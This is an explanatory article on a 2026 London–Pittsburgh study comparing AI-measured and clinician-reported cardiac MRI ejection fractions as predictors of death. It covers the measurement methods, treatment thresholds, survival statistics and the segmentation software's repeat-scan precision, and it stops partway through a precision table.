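# The 2026 City St George's and UCL study of AI heart measurements and survival

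## What ejection fraction is and how clinicians measure it from an MRI scan

Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that the heart pumps out in one beat. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 2 November 2026, researchers at City St George's, University of London, and University College London (UCL) examined heart MRI scans from 27,382 patients in the UK and the US. They found that ejection fractions from AI software were linked slightly more strongly with later death than those in clinicians' routine reports. AI software and a clinician can get different percentages for the same heart because of how ejection fraction is measured.

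### The formula

The left ventricle fills and squeezes about once a second. Cardiologists call its volume at the fullest point the end-diastolic volume (EDV), and its volume at the end of the squeeze the end-systolic volume (ESV). The difference between them, the stroke volume, is the blood that leaves in that beat. Ejection fraction (EF) is the stroke volume as a percentage of the full volume:

$$EF = \frac{EDV - ESV}{EDV} \times 100\%$$

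In a group of 98 healthy adults, software measured an average ventricular volume of 145 ml when full and 51 ml after contraction. The ventricle therefore pumped out 94 ml with each beat, or about 65% of its full volume, which is the ejection fraction. A healthy heart never empties completely, and the normal range in this group was roughly 55% to 75%.

Ejection fraction is a ratio, so it does not measure how much blood the body receives. A failing ventricle often stretches. One that holds 250 ml and pumps out 94 ml delivers as much blood per beat as the healthy ventricle above, but its ejection fraction is 38%. Clinicians can therefore use ejection fraction to detect a stretched, weak ventricle that they would miss from stroke volume alone. However, a patient who is breathless from heart failure can have a normal ejection fraction if the ventricle is stiff and thick-walled.

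### From scan to volume

Most patients get their first ejection fraction from ultrasound, not MRI. NICE's guideline for England's health service, *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018, last updated September 2025), puts ultrasound first and lists MRI among the alternatives when the ultrasound image is poor. Guideline Central's *Heart Failure* (2022), a summary of the current US guideline, gives much the same advice. Cardiologists nonetheless regard MRI as the best technique for measuring heart volumes.

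The images come from cine MRI, a series of pictures that shows the heart moving through one beat. The patient lies in the scanner with electrodes on the chest and holds their breath for a few seconds at a time while the machine images one slice of the heart. A single heartbeat is too short to capture a sharp moving picture, so the scanner collects data over several beats, uses the heart's electrical signal to sort the data by point in the cycle, and combines it into a short loop. The radiographer, who operates the scanner, positions the slices crosswise along the ventricle, from its base, where the valves are, to its tip. About ten slices usually cover the chamber, and a few more loops show the heart lengthwise. With a standard protocol, taking all the images can take as little as 15 minutes.

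The clinician then segments each image, marking which parts are blood, heart muscle or background. Blood looks bright on these images and muscle looks dark. In a common semi-automated method, the clinician sets a brightness threshold, the program draws a line around the bright region, and the clinician corrects the line by hand. Everything inside the corrected line counts as the blood pool.

Each outline encloses an area. Multiplying the area by the distance from one slice to the next gives the volume of a disc, and adding up the discs gives the volume of the ventricle:

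$$V = \sum_i A_i \times d$$

Here *A* is the area on each slice and *d* is the slice spacing. A circular outline five centimetres across has an area of about 20 square centimetres, so with slices one centimetre apart it adds about 20 ml. The clinician does this once for the fullest frame and again for the emptiest. One ejection fraction therefore requires perhaps twenty outlines, and a complete analysis by hand takes around 13 minutes.

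### Where judgement enters

In the middle of the ventricle, a bright disc sits inside a dark ring, and two readers will draw nearly the same line. Drawing the line is harder at the base, where the mitral valve separates the ventricle from the atrium above it. The valve is tilted, so a slice at that level can pass through both chambers. As the heart contracts, the valve also moves a centimetre or more towards the tip, while the slice positions stay fixed. A slice that contained ventricle when the heart was full may contain atrium once it has emptied, and the reader has to decide whether to count it.

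That decision can substantially change the measured ejection fraction. If the reader wrongly includes one extra 10 ml slice in the contracted frame of the healthy heart above, the measured end-systolic volume rises from 51 to 61 ml and the measured ejection fraction drops from 65% to 58%.

One remedy uses the lengthwise views, where the valve is easier to see. The reader or the software marks the points where the valve meets the muscle, fits a plane through them, and discards whatever lies on the atrial side. Joy, Moon and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Precision, prognosis, and clinical performance of rounded and trabecular segmentation*. They acknowledge that the cut may remove part of the channel leading out to the aorta, making the measured blood volume slightly low. If the patient holds their breath at a different depth for the lengthwise views, the heart also shifts and the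 plane no longer lines up with the slices.

Choosing the frames is a smaller decision, but mistakes in it always lower the ejection fraction, so they cannot cancel each other out. End-diastole is by definition the frame with the most blood, and end-systole is the frame with the least. A reader who picks a neighbouring frame therefore underestimates the volume at end-diastole or overestimates it at end-systole.

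Two papillary muscles project into the ventricle and anchor the mitral valve, and a mesh of fine muscular ridges, the trabeculae, lines its inner wall. Someone reading the scan can draw one smooth curve outside these structures and count them as blood (the "rounded" convention), or trace around them and count them as muscle (the "trabecular" convention). The rounded curve is quicker to draw but anatomically wrong. The field has not settled on either convention.

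Joy and colleagues compared the conventions by running software for each on the scans of 4,118 healthy people in UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers. Among women, the average ejection fraction was 66.5% with rounded outlines and 70.6% with trabecular ones; among men, it was 63.8% and 68.2%. The amount of blood leaving the heart barely differed between the conventions, but trabecular outlines exclude the small muscles from the blood pool. This reduced the average full volume, which is the denominator of ejection fraction, from 124 to 114 ml in women and from 164 to 150 ml in men.

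Switching from rounded to trabecular outlines raises the measured ejection fraction in some patients and lowers it in others. When the same team applied both methods to 1,215 hospital patients in Pittsburgh, 117 fell below 35% with rounded outlines and 119 with trabecular ones. Although those totals are close, 44 patients were on different sides of the line depending on the method, so 21 must have fallen below 35% only with rounded outlines and 23 only with trabecular ones. At 50%, 71 patients changed sides, 39 in one direction and 32 in the other. A correction of four points, which would be about right for healthy volunteers, would therefore misclassify many of the patients whose treatment depends on the measurement. The Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance publishes separate normal ranges for the two methods, but many treatment guidelines give a threshold without specifying either.

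### What the number decides

Doctors classify heart failure by ejection fraction, and the class affects which drugs they prescribe. NICE defines "reduced" as 40% or less, "mildly reduced" as 41% to 49%, and "preserved" as 50% or more. It tells clinicians to offer patients in the reduced group four drugs together: an ACE inhibitor, a beta-blocker, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist and an SGLT2 inhibitor. Its advice for the mildly reduced group is weaker, asking clinicians to "consider" the same four drugs. For the preserved group, they should consider a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist and an SGLT2 inhibitor. The 2022 US guideline uses the same ejection fraction thresholds.

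In the guideline it released on 28 August, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) removed the middle category, mildly reduced ejection fraction, and defined reduced as anything below 50%. Marianna Adamo, who co-chaired the work, explained that patients in the old middle category have a similar disease and benefit from similar treatments. A heart failure patient with an ejection fraction of 45% is therefore classed as reduced under the European guideline but mildly reduced under the British one.

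The European simplification removes the class boundary at 40% and makes the one at 50% more important, because a small measurement error there can now move a patient between the only two classes left. Some of the new European treatment recommendations listed by Guideline Central (2026) still use other cutoffs. The one for ACE inhibitors in people who have heart damage but no symptoms yet applies at 40% or less, and the one for two weight-loss drugs in obese patients with heart failure applies at 45% or more.

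Some cardiologists want to rely less on exact figures. *Second Universal Definition of Heart Failure* (Walsh, Køber and colleagues, 2026), a consensus document from the main American, European and world heart bodies, moves away from rigid cut-offs and groups patients by whether their ejection fraction is reduced, preserved or improved. The new definition takes account of differences by sex, age and ethnicity, according to the World Heart Federation's *Global experts update heart failure definition to improve prevention, diagnosis and care* (2026), and will form the basis of the next US guideline, due in late 2027. Lars Køber co-chaired both this June document and the August European guideline, which sets a firm cut-off at 50%. The two approaches are in some tension, but prescribers need a definite cut-off to work with.

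The stakes are higher with implantable defibrillators, devices that monitor the heart's rhythm and deliver a shock if it becomes dangerous. Here the usual threshold is 35% or below, and the three sets of guidance agree on it, with different conditions attached:

- In its separate guidance on devices, NICE recommends defibrillators and resynchronisation pacemakers (which make the two sides of the heart beat together) as options at 35% or less. The choice between them depends on the patient's symptoms and the electrical trace.
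- The US guideline recommends a defibrillator at 35% or less for patients with mild to moderate symptoms who are on drug treatment and can expect to live more than a year, as Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2022) reproduces it. After a heart attack the patient must first wait at least 40 days. For heart attack survivors without symptoms the line is lower, at 30%.
- European practice also uses 35%, despite optimised drug treatment. The recommendation is firmer when blocked coronary arteries caused the damage than when something else did, according to *Cardiac implantable electronic devices in heart failure*, which adds that patients with certain heart muscle diseases can qualify above the line.

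People who have already survived a cardiac arrest from a dangerous rhythm can qualify whatever their ejection fraction.

The risk of sudden death does not change abruptly at an ejection fraction of 35%, and most sudden cardiac deaths happen to people with milder reductions. The CMR GUIDE trial, whose results the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported on the day of the new guideline, tested whether the threshold should be higher. Investigators randomly assigned 353 patients with an ejection fraction of 36% to 50% and scarring visible on MRI to receive either a defibrillator or a device that only records the heartbeat. Sudden cardiac death or a serious rhythm disturbance occurred in 7.8% of the defibrillator group and 9.2% of the other group. The hazard ratio was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.58, so the trial cannot rule out either a large benefit or a substantial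 harm. There were fewer sudden deaths with the defibrillator (1.7% against 5.8%), and patients under 70 seemed to benefit, but the main result was neutral. For now, a patient with an ejection fraction of 34% is a candidate for a defibrillator and a patient at 37% usually is not, although two measurements of the same heart could easily differ by that much.

Heart surgeons also use ejection fraction to estimate a patient's chance of dying from an operation. Calculators such as EuroSCORE II take it as an input, and a low value raises the estimate. Some chemotherapy drugs injure heart muscle, so doctors repeat the scan during cancer treatment to catch a decline in ejection fraction before symptoms appear. A reader who treats the slice at the valve differently from one scan to the next can measure a decline that never happened or miss a real one.

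### Precision and accuracy

Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same heart agree, and accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value. A reader who always includes the extra slice at the valve will report 58% for the healthy heart above each time, which is precise but wrong by seven percentage points.

Researchers can test precision directly with a scan-rescan test, in which they scan the same person twice, before the heart has had time to change much, and compare the results. Accuracy is harder to test because nobody can directly measure the true volume of blood in a living patient's beating ventricle. A plastic model filled with a known volume of water can check the scanner, but it has no trabeculae and no moving valve. Researchers usually use an expert's tracing as the reference instead, but experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings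 of the same scan. Software that closely matches an expert will also reproduce any consistent errors that expert makes. Researchers can also check measurements indirectly, without knowing the true volume, by comparing how well two measurements of the same hearts separated the patients who later died from those who survived.

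## The November 2026 study and its results

The City St George's and UCL team used old scans to compare two heart measurements against later deaths, which gave them a large number of patients and years of follow-up. According to a secondary report, *AI Cardiac MRI Beats Clinicians at Predicting Mortality* (Yesil, 2026), the study included 27,382 patients. Of these, 26,106 were scanned in London between 2014 and 2019, at hospitals linked to Barts Heart Centre, and 1,276 were scanned at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2010 and 2016. Over a median follow-up of 5.6 years, 3,458 patients (13%) died.

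All the patients had known or suspected heart disease. The team included them consecutively, in the order they were scanned, instead of choosing clear images or typical cases. Segmentation software tends to do worst on blurred scans and oddly shaped hearts, so leaving those out would make it look more accurate than it is.

Fewer than one patient in twenty was American, so this was mostly a London study. The team may have studied the Pittsburgh patients before, too. Joy and colleagues compared rounded and trabecular outlines in 1,215 consecutive patients from the same centre, and the two groups probably overlap. The outcome in that paper was death or a hospital admission with heart failure, which occurred in 24% of patients, whereas the new study counted only deaths.

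### Two figures for each heart

Every patient had two ejection fraction measurements. A clinician recorded one in the routine report at the time of the scan, and the team later produced the other by running deep-learning software on the stored images. Nobody corrected the software's outlines by hand, according to International Business Times' *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds* (2026). In that respect, the test was stricter than hospital use would be, because a clinician can redraw a bad outline.

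The comparison also put the clinicians at a disadvantage, because their measurements came from routine reports made by many people, working at ordinary speed, over several years. Experts did not remeasure the scans for the study, although the university's release could give that impression by describing the comparison as one with "experienced clinicians". The results therefore apply to ejection fraction as hospitals reported it, and a panel of specialists with plenty of time might have done better.

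The outcome was death from any cause, or all-cause mortality. Deaths are easy to count, and nobody has to judge whether heart disease caused them. But the count includes deaths from cancers, infections and accidents that no heart measurement could predict, so even a perfectly accurate measurement of ejection fraction would predict all-cause mortality only moderately well.

### The team and its earlier presentations

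George Joy, a clinical lecturer at City St George's, was the lead author. Rhodri Davies, an associate professor at UCL who invented the software, was the senior author. Karan Punjabi and G. Searle are listed after Joy in the image credit in Healthcare in Europe's *AI predicts patient survival from cardiac MRI scans better than clinicians* (2026), which carries the university's release. The release lists funding from a clinical lectureship from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the British government's health research funder, as well as from the NIHR's biomedical research centre at University College London Hospitals and an award from the British Heart Foundation, a charity.

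None of those funders is a company, but Davies has an obvious interest in how well the tool performs. The study's design limits how much that interest could affect the result, because deaths are hard to miscount and the team did not change the software's output. The researchers still had choices to make in the analysis, and the best check on those would be for an unconnected group to repeat the study.

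The group had been making the same case for two years before the paper came out. At the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) congress on 1 September 2024, it presented *AI derived myocardial left ventricular volumes outperforms clinician segmentation* (2024); ESC lists Punjabi, then at Barts Health, as the contributor. The same year, the *Journal of Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance* published *AI Left Ventricular Segmentation Outperforms Humans for Prediction of All-cause Mortality* (2024), by Joy, Knott and colleagues, on patients with known or suspected coronary disease. A speaker from City St George's presented *AI exceeds clinician performance for left ventricular segmentation of cardiac MRI* (2025) at the next ESC congress, on 29 August 2025. All three came from the same group, so they should not count as independent confirmations of the 2026 result.

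### What predicted what

The software measured only ejection fraction. It did not use information about how long the patients lived, and it did not predict their survival.

The clinicians, like the software, had recorded an ejection fraction, not a forecast of survival. The researchers then analysed the deaths using a survival model, a separate statistical model that relates a patient's characteristics to the risk of dying. They fitted it once with the software's figure and once with the clinicians' figure, and compared the two.

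The usual survival model, and the one Joy and colleagues used in their earlier paper, is the Cox proportional hazards model. In its simplest form it is:

$$h(t) = h_0(t) \times e^{\beta x}$$

Here *h(t)* is the risk of dying at time *t* for a patient who has lived that long, *h₀(t)* is a baseline risk shared by all patients, and *x* is the ejection fraction. Fitting the model finds the *β* that best matches the deaths. If *β* were −0.03, for example, a patient with an ejection fraction of 40% would have about 1.35 times the risk of a patient at 50%, since *e* to the power 0.3 is about 1.35.

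The release opens by describing the AI measurements as "more strongly linked to how long patients live". Some headlines were less careful: Healthcare in Europe's said AI predicts survival "better than clinicians", and Yesil's said it beats them at predicting mortality. The study did not compare doctors' and AI's predictions of how long patients would live. A cardiologist judging a patient's outlook would consider age, symptoms, other illnesses and any scarring on the scan, and the study did not test that judgement.

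### Ranking patients with the C-index

The published comparison rests on three statistics. Yesil is the source for all the values:

| Statistic | Software's ejection fraction | Clinicians' ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|
| C-index, ejection fraction alone | 0.669 | 0.637 |
| C-index, with age and sex added | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| AIC, ejection fraction alone (lower is better) | 57,936 | 58,097 |
| Chi-squared when added to the other figure | 168 (p < 0.0001) | 7.5 (p = 0.023) |

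The other coverage agrees with these numbers where it reports them. International Business Times gives the same numbers of patients, deaths and years of follow-up, but describes the statistical results in words. It says the software's figure gave better model fit and marginally better discrimination (the ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones) than the clinicians' figure. It also says that adding the software's figure to the clinicians' brought a substantial improvement, while adding the clinicians' figure to the software's brought only a slight one.

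The C-index is the easiest of the three to picture. It is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Take four imaginary patients, and assume that a lower ejection fraction means a higher risk:

| Patient | Ejection fraction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Died after 1 year |
| B | 55% | Died after 3 years |
| C | 45% | Still alive at 6 years |
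| D | 62% | Alive at 2 years, when follow-up ended |

Patient A died first and had the lowest ejection fraction, so the three pairs that include A are in the right order. C outlived B but had the lower ejection fraction, so that pair is in the wrong order. B and D are not comparable because D may have died before or after B. C and D are not comparable because neither has a recorded death. Three of the four comparable pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives a C-index of 0.75.

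If another reader measures B's heart at 44%, B falls below C, all four pairs are in the right order, and the C-index rises to 1. If the same reader also measures A at 35% instead of 30%, the C-index stays at 1, because A is still the lowest. Better measurement can improve the C-index only when it changes the order.

In the study, ejection fraction on its own put about 67 pairs in every hundred in the right order when the software had measured it, and about 64 when clinicians had. Tossing a coin would get 50. The software's lead was therefore about three pairs per hundred. (Yesil gives the gap as 0.033, although the two scores in the table differ by 0.032. Rounding explains the mismatch.)

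Adding age and sex raised both models' scores and nearly closed the gap between them. The model with the software's figure then ordered 78.1% of pairs correctly, and the model with the clinicians' figure ordered 77.7% correctly.

In their earlier paper, Joy and colleagues gave 0.05 as the cut-off for a significantly better C-index. If they meant a difference of 0.05 between two models, which is the natural reading, the new study's unadjusted difference is below the cut-off and its adjusted difference is less than a tenth of it.

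### Measuring fit with the AIC and the likelihood-ratio test

The C-index uses only the order of the predicted risks, so a model that puts one patient's risk at ten times another's gets the same credit as a model that puts it at 1.01 times. The other two statistics also use the sizes of the risks. Both are based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed deaths under the fitted model.

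For each death, a Cox model calculates the patient's predicted risk as a share of the total predicted risk for everyone still alive and in follow-up that day. The likelihood is the product of these shares. A measurement that tracks survival closely produces larger shares for the patients who died, which raises the likelihood.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) turns the likelihood into a score, with a penalty for complexity:

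$$AIC = 2k - 2\ln L$$

*L* is the likelihood and *k* is the number of quantities that the model has to estimate from the data. Without the penalty, adding variables would always improve a model's score, whether or not they were useful. The total mostly reflects how many deaths there were, so only the difference between two models of the same patients is meaningful. Here that difference is 58,097 minus 57,936, or 161 points in favour of the software's figure. In their earlier paper, Joy and colleagues took a drop of more than 4 as a sign of better fit, and this drop is about forty times that threshold.

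The AIC comparison sets one ejection fraction against the other. The likelihood-ratio test shows whether having both is better than having one. The researchers fit a model with a single figure, add the second figure, and measure the improvement:

$$\chi^2 = 2(\ln L_{both} - \ln L_{one})$$

Adding even a useless figure to a model tends to improve the fit slightly by chance, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would usually produce to count as evidence. Adding the software's figure to the clinicians' gave a chi-squared of 168, far more than chance could explain. Adding the clinicians' figure to the software's gave 7.5, with a p-value of 0.023, meaning a useless figure would do at least that well about once in 43 tries.

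A chi-squared of 7.5 gives the reported p-value of 0.023 if adding ejection fraction put two new terms in the model, and 0.006 if it put in one. A straight-line relationship between ejection fraction and risk needs only one term, so the researchers probably fitted a curve, which would let the risk rise at unusually high ejection fractions as well as at low ones.

The test results can be checked against the AICs. Both tests end at the same combined model, so subtracting one chi-squared from the other removes that model and leaves the direct comparison between the two single-figure models:

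$$168 - 7.5 = 160.5 \approx 161$$

The AIC gap measures the same thing as the chi-squared gap if the two single-figure models are equally complex, because their penalties then cancel out. The half-point difference between the two gaps is due to rounding. The match is some reassurance that the four numbers, which come from a secondary report, were copied correctly, since an error in any of them would probably have spoiled it. It also indicates that the chi-squared values belong to the models without age and sex, because the AICs describe those models.

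The same arithmetic gives the combined model an AIC of about 57,932.5. The better fit takes 7.5 off the starting value of 57,936, and the penalty for two extra quantities adds 4. Once the software's figure is in the model, adding the clinicians' figure improves the AIC by only 3.5 points, just under the team's earlier threshold of 4. The software's figure already contained nearly all the information about survival in the clinicians' figure, but the reverse was not true.

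Yesil overstates the result of the second test in saying it showed that "human oversight added minimal value to AI". The test added a clinician's separate measurement to the software's measurement for every patient, whereas oversight means checking the software's outlines and correcting the bad ones. Catching a few gross errors could be very useful even if averaging in the clinicians' own measurements was not.

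### Why such strong evidence goes with a small gain

An AIC gap of 161 seems far larger than a C-index gap of 0.004, mostly because the statistics measure different things. Some of the contrast also comes from comparing a model without age and sex to one with them. The AIC and chi-squared grow with the number of patients because they measure how sure one can be that a difference exists. The C-index measures how large the difference is, and it stays about the same however many patients the researchers add.

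The AIC gap of 161 means that the two log-likelihoods differ by half that, 80.5, or about 0.023 for each of the 3,458 deaths. If the team used a Cox model and included all the deaths, the typical patient who died had a share of the total risk only about 2.4% larger with the software's figure than with the clinicians'. That difference is tiny for one patient, but multiplied across all the deaths, it makes the observed pattern about 10³⁵ times more probable under the model with the software's figure than under the model with the clinicians'.

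The university's release calls the AI measurements "slightly but significantly better". "Slightly" describes the size of the difference, and "significantly" is used in the statistical sense, meaning that the difference is unlikely to be luck. Even a small difference can be significant if there is enough data. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, ten tosses are too few to show the bias, but a hundred thousand will leave no real doubt about it, even though someone betting on heads will still lose 49 times in a hundred.

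*Evaluating the Added Predictive Ability of a New Marker* (2008), a paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, discussed this problem with the area under the curve (AUC), the equivalent of the C-index for yes-or-no outcomes. A new marker needs a very strong association with the outcome to raise the AUC by a meaningful amount, and none of the many proposed markers had an association nearly that strong. Some scientists concluded that medicine should wait for better markers. Others concluded that it needed better ways to measure a marker's value, such as counting how many patients the marker moves from one risk category to another.

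### Why age leaves so little room

Age is the main reason the C-index gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.004. In the general adult population, the risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a 77-year-old patient has about 16 times the risk of a 45-year-old based on age alone. A somewhat better ejection fraction will not reverse their risk ranking, and a hospital population of mixed ages contains a great many such pairs.

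Few pairs of patients are left whose order could change, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a ten-point fall in ejection fraction raises the risk of death by 30%. If the software and the clinician disagree by five points about a patient, switching from one figure to the other changes that patient's predicted risk by about 14%, the same as a year and a half of ageing would. The switch therefore leaves patients in the order set by their ages, except where two had almost the same predicted risk, such as two men of about the same age with similar hearts.

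Any heart measurement would face the same obstacle, so the two ejection fractions may not be interchangeable even though the gain was only 0.004. But the software's figure adds very little to a forecast of death when a doctor already knows the patient's age and sex. Doctors always know both, which makes the adjusted comparison more relevant to prognosis. The software's larger lead before adjustment may also have come partly from its figure varying more closely with age or sex, which would have helped it rank patients without providing new information about their hearts.

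Yesil also concludes that a gain this small means AI will rarely alter risk tiers for individual patients, but this does not follow, because the C-index is an average over pairs of patients. Patients who move in opposite directions can leave it almost unchanged, just as they left the total number below 35% almost unchanged between rounded and trabecular outlines. Doctors offer defibrillators and drugs according to ejection fraction thresholds rather than a risk score that includes age, so two sets of measurements could predict death equally well and still lead to different treatment for a fair number of people. To find out how many, researchers would have to count the patients who crossed each threshold when the software's figure replaced the clinician's.

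### Coronary patients and the size of the effect

The researchers also looked separately at patients with obstructive coronary artery disease, in whom narrowed arteries restrict the blood supply to the heart muscle. International Business Times reports similar patterns in this group. The full cohort had "known or suspected" heart disease, so it mixed many conditions and included some patients whose hearts turned out to be healthy. If the advantage had disappeared among patients with one definite disease, that would have suggested that the mixture was producing it. However, the coronary patients came from the same cohort, and the analysis used the same software and set of clinical reports, so any bias in the main comparison could also have affected this one.

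In the release, Joy called the effect "a small but meaningful improvement in identifying patients at higher risk". Joy also told *Medical News Today* that the improvement "was small", but that small gains in precision could be meaningful across thousands of patients, especially those at highest risk (interview reproduced in O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI could improve doctors' ability to predict survival using heart scans*). Davies made a similar argument in the release about "modest improvements in accuracy".

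"Small" fairly describes a gain of three pairs in a hundred and overstates one of four in a thousand. "Meaningful" is harder to support from these results. A small gain repeated across thousands of patients helps them only if it changes what their doctors do, and the doctors in this study had acted on the clinicians' figures, not the software's. O'Sullivan also notes that the study did not establish that introducing AI reduces deaths. Joy's "precision" and Davies's "accuracy" are inferences. A more precise measurement would be expected to have a closer link with survival, but the survival comparison did not include repeat measurements of the same heart to test precision, and it had no true volume against which to check the accuracy of either figure.

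## How the software works and what repeat scans show about its precision

The group behind the survival study had already tested the precision of its software on 109 people who each had two scans. *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Davies, Augusto and colleagues, 2022) described the original software and its first repeat-scan test. Joy and colleagues repeated the test with an updated version in their 2026 paper on rounded and trabecular outlines. The November study presumably used a version of this software, since Davies invented it.

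### From images to an ejection fraction

The software follows roughly the same steps as a clinician, but first it puts the images into a standard position, because hearts sit at different angles in different people and scanners save images at different sizes.

The software aligns each image using the position data that the scanner stores with it. It finds the point where a crosswise slice meets two lengthwise views, the two-chamber view (left atrium and left ventricle) and the four-chamber view (both sides of the heart). It centres the picture on that point and rotates it until the line of the two-chamber view is vertical. It then rescales the picture so that each pixel covers one square millimetre, crops it to 160 by 160 pixels, caps the brightest 1% of pixels, and stretches the remaining brightness values to run from 0 to 1. The channel to the aorta now points the same way in every patient,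 which reduces the variation in the images passed to the next stage.

The software uses a type of neural network called a U-net to label each pixel as blood, muscle or background. In the first half of the network, small filters combine each pixel with others nearby, and each filter produces a map of where some pattern occurs, such as a bright-to-dark edge. The network keeps only the strongest response in each two-by-two block, which halves the map's width and height, and then applies more filters to the smaller map. After four rounds the map is 10 by 10, and each point summarises a wide area of the chest.

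These coarse maps show roughly where the ventricle is but not exactly where its edge lies. The second half of the network enlarges them in four steps, and at each step it adds in the map of the same size from the first half, which still has the fine detail. In a diagram, the shrinking and enlarging halves form a U. The network outputs three scores for every pixel, one for each label, and assigns the label with the highest score.

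The software then cuts the stack off at the mitral valve, using the valve plane described earlier. Other networks mark two points on the valve in each of the two lengthwise views, and the software places all four in three-dimensional space. Four points rarely lie exactly on one plane, so the software fits the plane that comes closest to all of them.

The plane probably matters a good deal for precision. Without one, a clinician has to include or exclude a whole slice at the base. With one, the software can divide a 10 ml slice down the middle and count 5 ml of it. If the patient lies slightly differently at the next scan, the software might count 6 ml, while the clinician's count for that slice could change from zero to 10 ml. Joy and colleagues report that using the plane improved agreement between repeat scans in their earlier work.

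Finally, the software adds up the slices to get the volume in every frame of the loop, often 25 in total, and takes the largest and smallest volumes. A clinician usually picks these two frames by eye and outlines only those. Measuring every frame avoids underestimating the difference between the two volumes by choosing a neighbouring frame. It may slightly overestimate the difference instead, because noise in the measurements tends to make the largest of 25 volumes a little too large and the smallest a little too small.

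### The training scans

A U-net starts with random settings and learns from examples that people have outlined. For each example, the training program compares the network's labels with the human ones and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the mismatch. It goes through all the examples many times. Joy and colleagues needed 350 passes for their trabecular network, which took three hours on one graphics card.

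The training examples came from 1,923 patients at 13 institutions in three countries, scanned on ten models of scanner made by Siemens, Philips and General Electric. Davies and colleagues report that the set contained 60,000 outlines and covered nine clinical conditions. It included healthy volunteers, athletes (whose hearts enlarge with training), people who had had heart attacks, and people with one of several diseases that thicken or stretch the heart muscle. The researchers deliberately included this variety because networks often do badly on types of scan missing from their training.

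Three cardiology trainees drew the original rounded outlines, and James Moon, a UCL cardiologist with more than 15 years' experience of heart MRI, reviewed and adjusted them. The team then trained a network, looked for anatomically impossible results, and traced them to mistakes in the training outlines. Correcting those outlines and retraining the network removed the errors. At the base of the heart, the team departed from normal practice by outlining the whole slice at the valve and one more slice beyond it, in the atrium, so that the valve plane would cut through the outlined region.

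All of these patients were well enough to consent to a research study, so the training set probably contained few of the sickest people hospitals scan. It also left out people born with malformed hearts, and the developers do not expect the software to work on them.

### Why software can be steadier than the people who trained it

Software that learns from clinicians' outlines can be more consistent than the clinicians, because it learns from thousands of outlines and their random errors partly cancel. For example, suppose clinicians would mark a certain kind of pixel on the blurred edge of the ventricle as blood 70% of the time. The training penalty in the 2026 version, cross-entropy, is lowest when the network gives "blood" a score of 0.7 for such pixels. The network picks the label with the highest score, so it labels them as blood every time. A clinician who outlined the heart twice would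 give such a pixel two different labels 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the clinicians share. If they all draw the line a millimetre too far out, the network will learn to do the same. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, tested both kinds of error by adding them to the outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans and training four networks on the altered outlines. They measured each network's performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. Identical outlines score 1.

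Vorontsov and Kadoury warped every outline at random, differently on each pass through the data. Mild distortion did no measurable harm, and even unrealistically large distortion lowered the Dice score by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline five pixels in the same direction lowered it by about 10%. They also tried erasing about half of each tumour. Always erasing the left side lowered the score by 5% to 8%, while erasing a random rectangle of varying size did not lower it. These were artificial errors on an organ other than the heart, and they did not determine how much of the disagreement between real annotators is systematic.

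The same thing happens outside imaging. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), researchers trained a model on facts from simulated experts who each had only a fifth of them right. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly. The experts' errors were independent, though, which is harder to achieve in a hospital. Moon had checked all the trainees' outlines, so some of the remaining errors probably came from his own habits and recurred throughout the collection.

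*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) presents a method intended to separate the two kinds of error. It assigns each annotator a bias and a variability, so that a developer can work out how each affects the result. The heart software has no such step. Its developers have relied on repeat scans to measure its consistency and on expert inspection to catch obvious mistakes.

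### Scanning the same people twice

Bhuva (2019) and a team based mainly in London assembled the repeat scans. Five British hospitals scanned people twice, 82% on the same day and 96% within a week, which is too soon for most hearts to change. Patients scanned twice in one day got off the table in between, so the radiographer had to position the slices again. With one duplicate removed, the set contains 109 people: 32 who had had heart attacks, 17 with thickened hearts, 17 with other heart muscle disease, 8 being monitored because of cancer treatment, 5 with kidney disease, and 30 healthy volunteers. Readers worked from random code numbers and did not know which scans were pairs.

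The usual measure of precision in such a test is the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the typical scatter between measurements of one person, as a percentage of that person's average. With two scans each, the formula is:

$$CoV = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d_i^2/2}{m_i^2}} \times 100\%$$

Here *n* is the number of people, *dᵢ* is the difference between one person's two results, and *mᵢ* is their average. If someone's ejection fraction is 58% on the first scan and 62% on the second, the average is 60%, the standard deviation of the pair is 4 divided by √2, or 2.8 points, and the coefficient of variation is 2.8 divided by 60, or 4.7%. The coefficient is a percentage of the average, so 4.7% here means 2.8 points of ejection fraction, not 4.7.

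Bhuva tested an earlier network, trained on 599 patients who all had the same valve disease, and found it no more precise than human readers. Its ejection fractions varied by 8.8% between paired scans, compared with 6.1% for an expert and 8.3% for trainees, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In 2022, Davies and colleagues ran their new software on the same pairs of scans. Its ejection fractions varied by 4.2%, compared with 6.0% for three clinicians and 10.4% for a commercial program from the Canadian company Circle.

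The 2026 paper has the most recent figures, with separate results for the two outlining conventions. Joy and colleagues compared the software with a single experienced clinician, who drew rounded outlines. Nobody corrected the software's outlines, including the bad ones. The table gives the coefficient of variation for each measurement:

| Measurement | Clinician | Software, rounded | Software, trabecular |
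|---|---|---|---|
| Volume when full | 6.0% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Volume when emptiest | 10.5% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Stroke volume | 9.2% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Mass of heart muscle | 4.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
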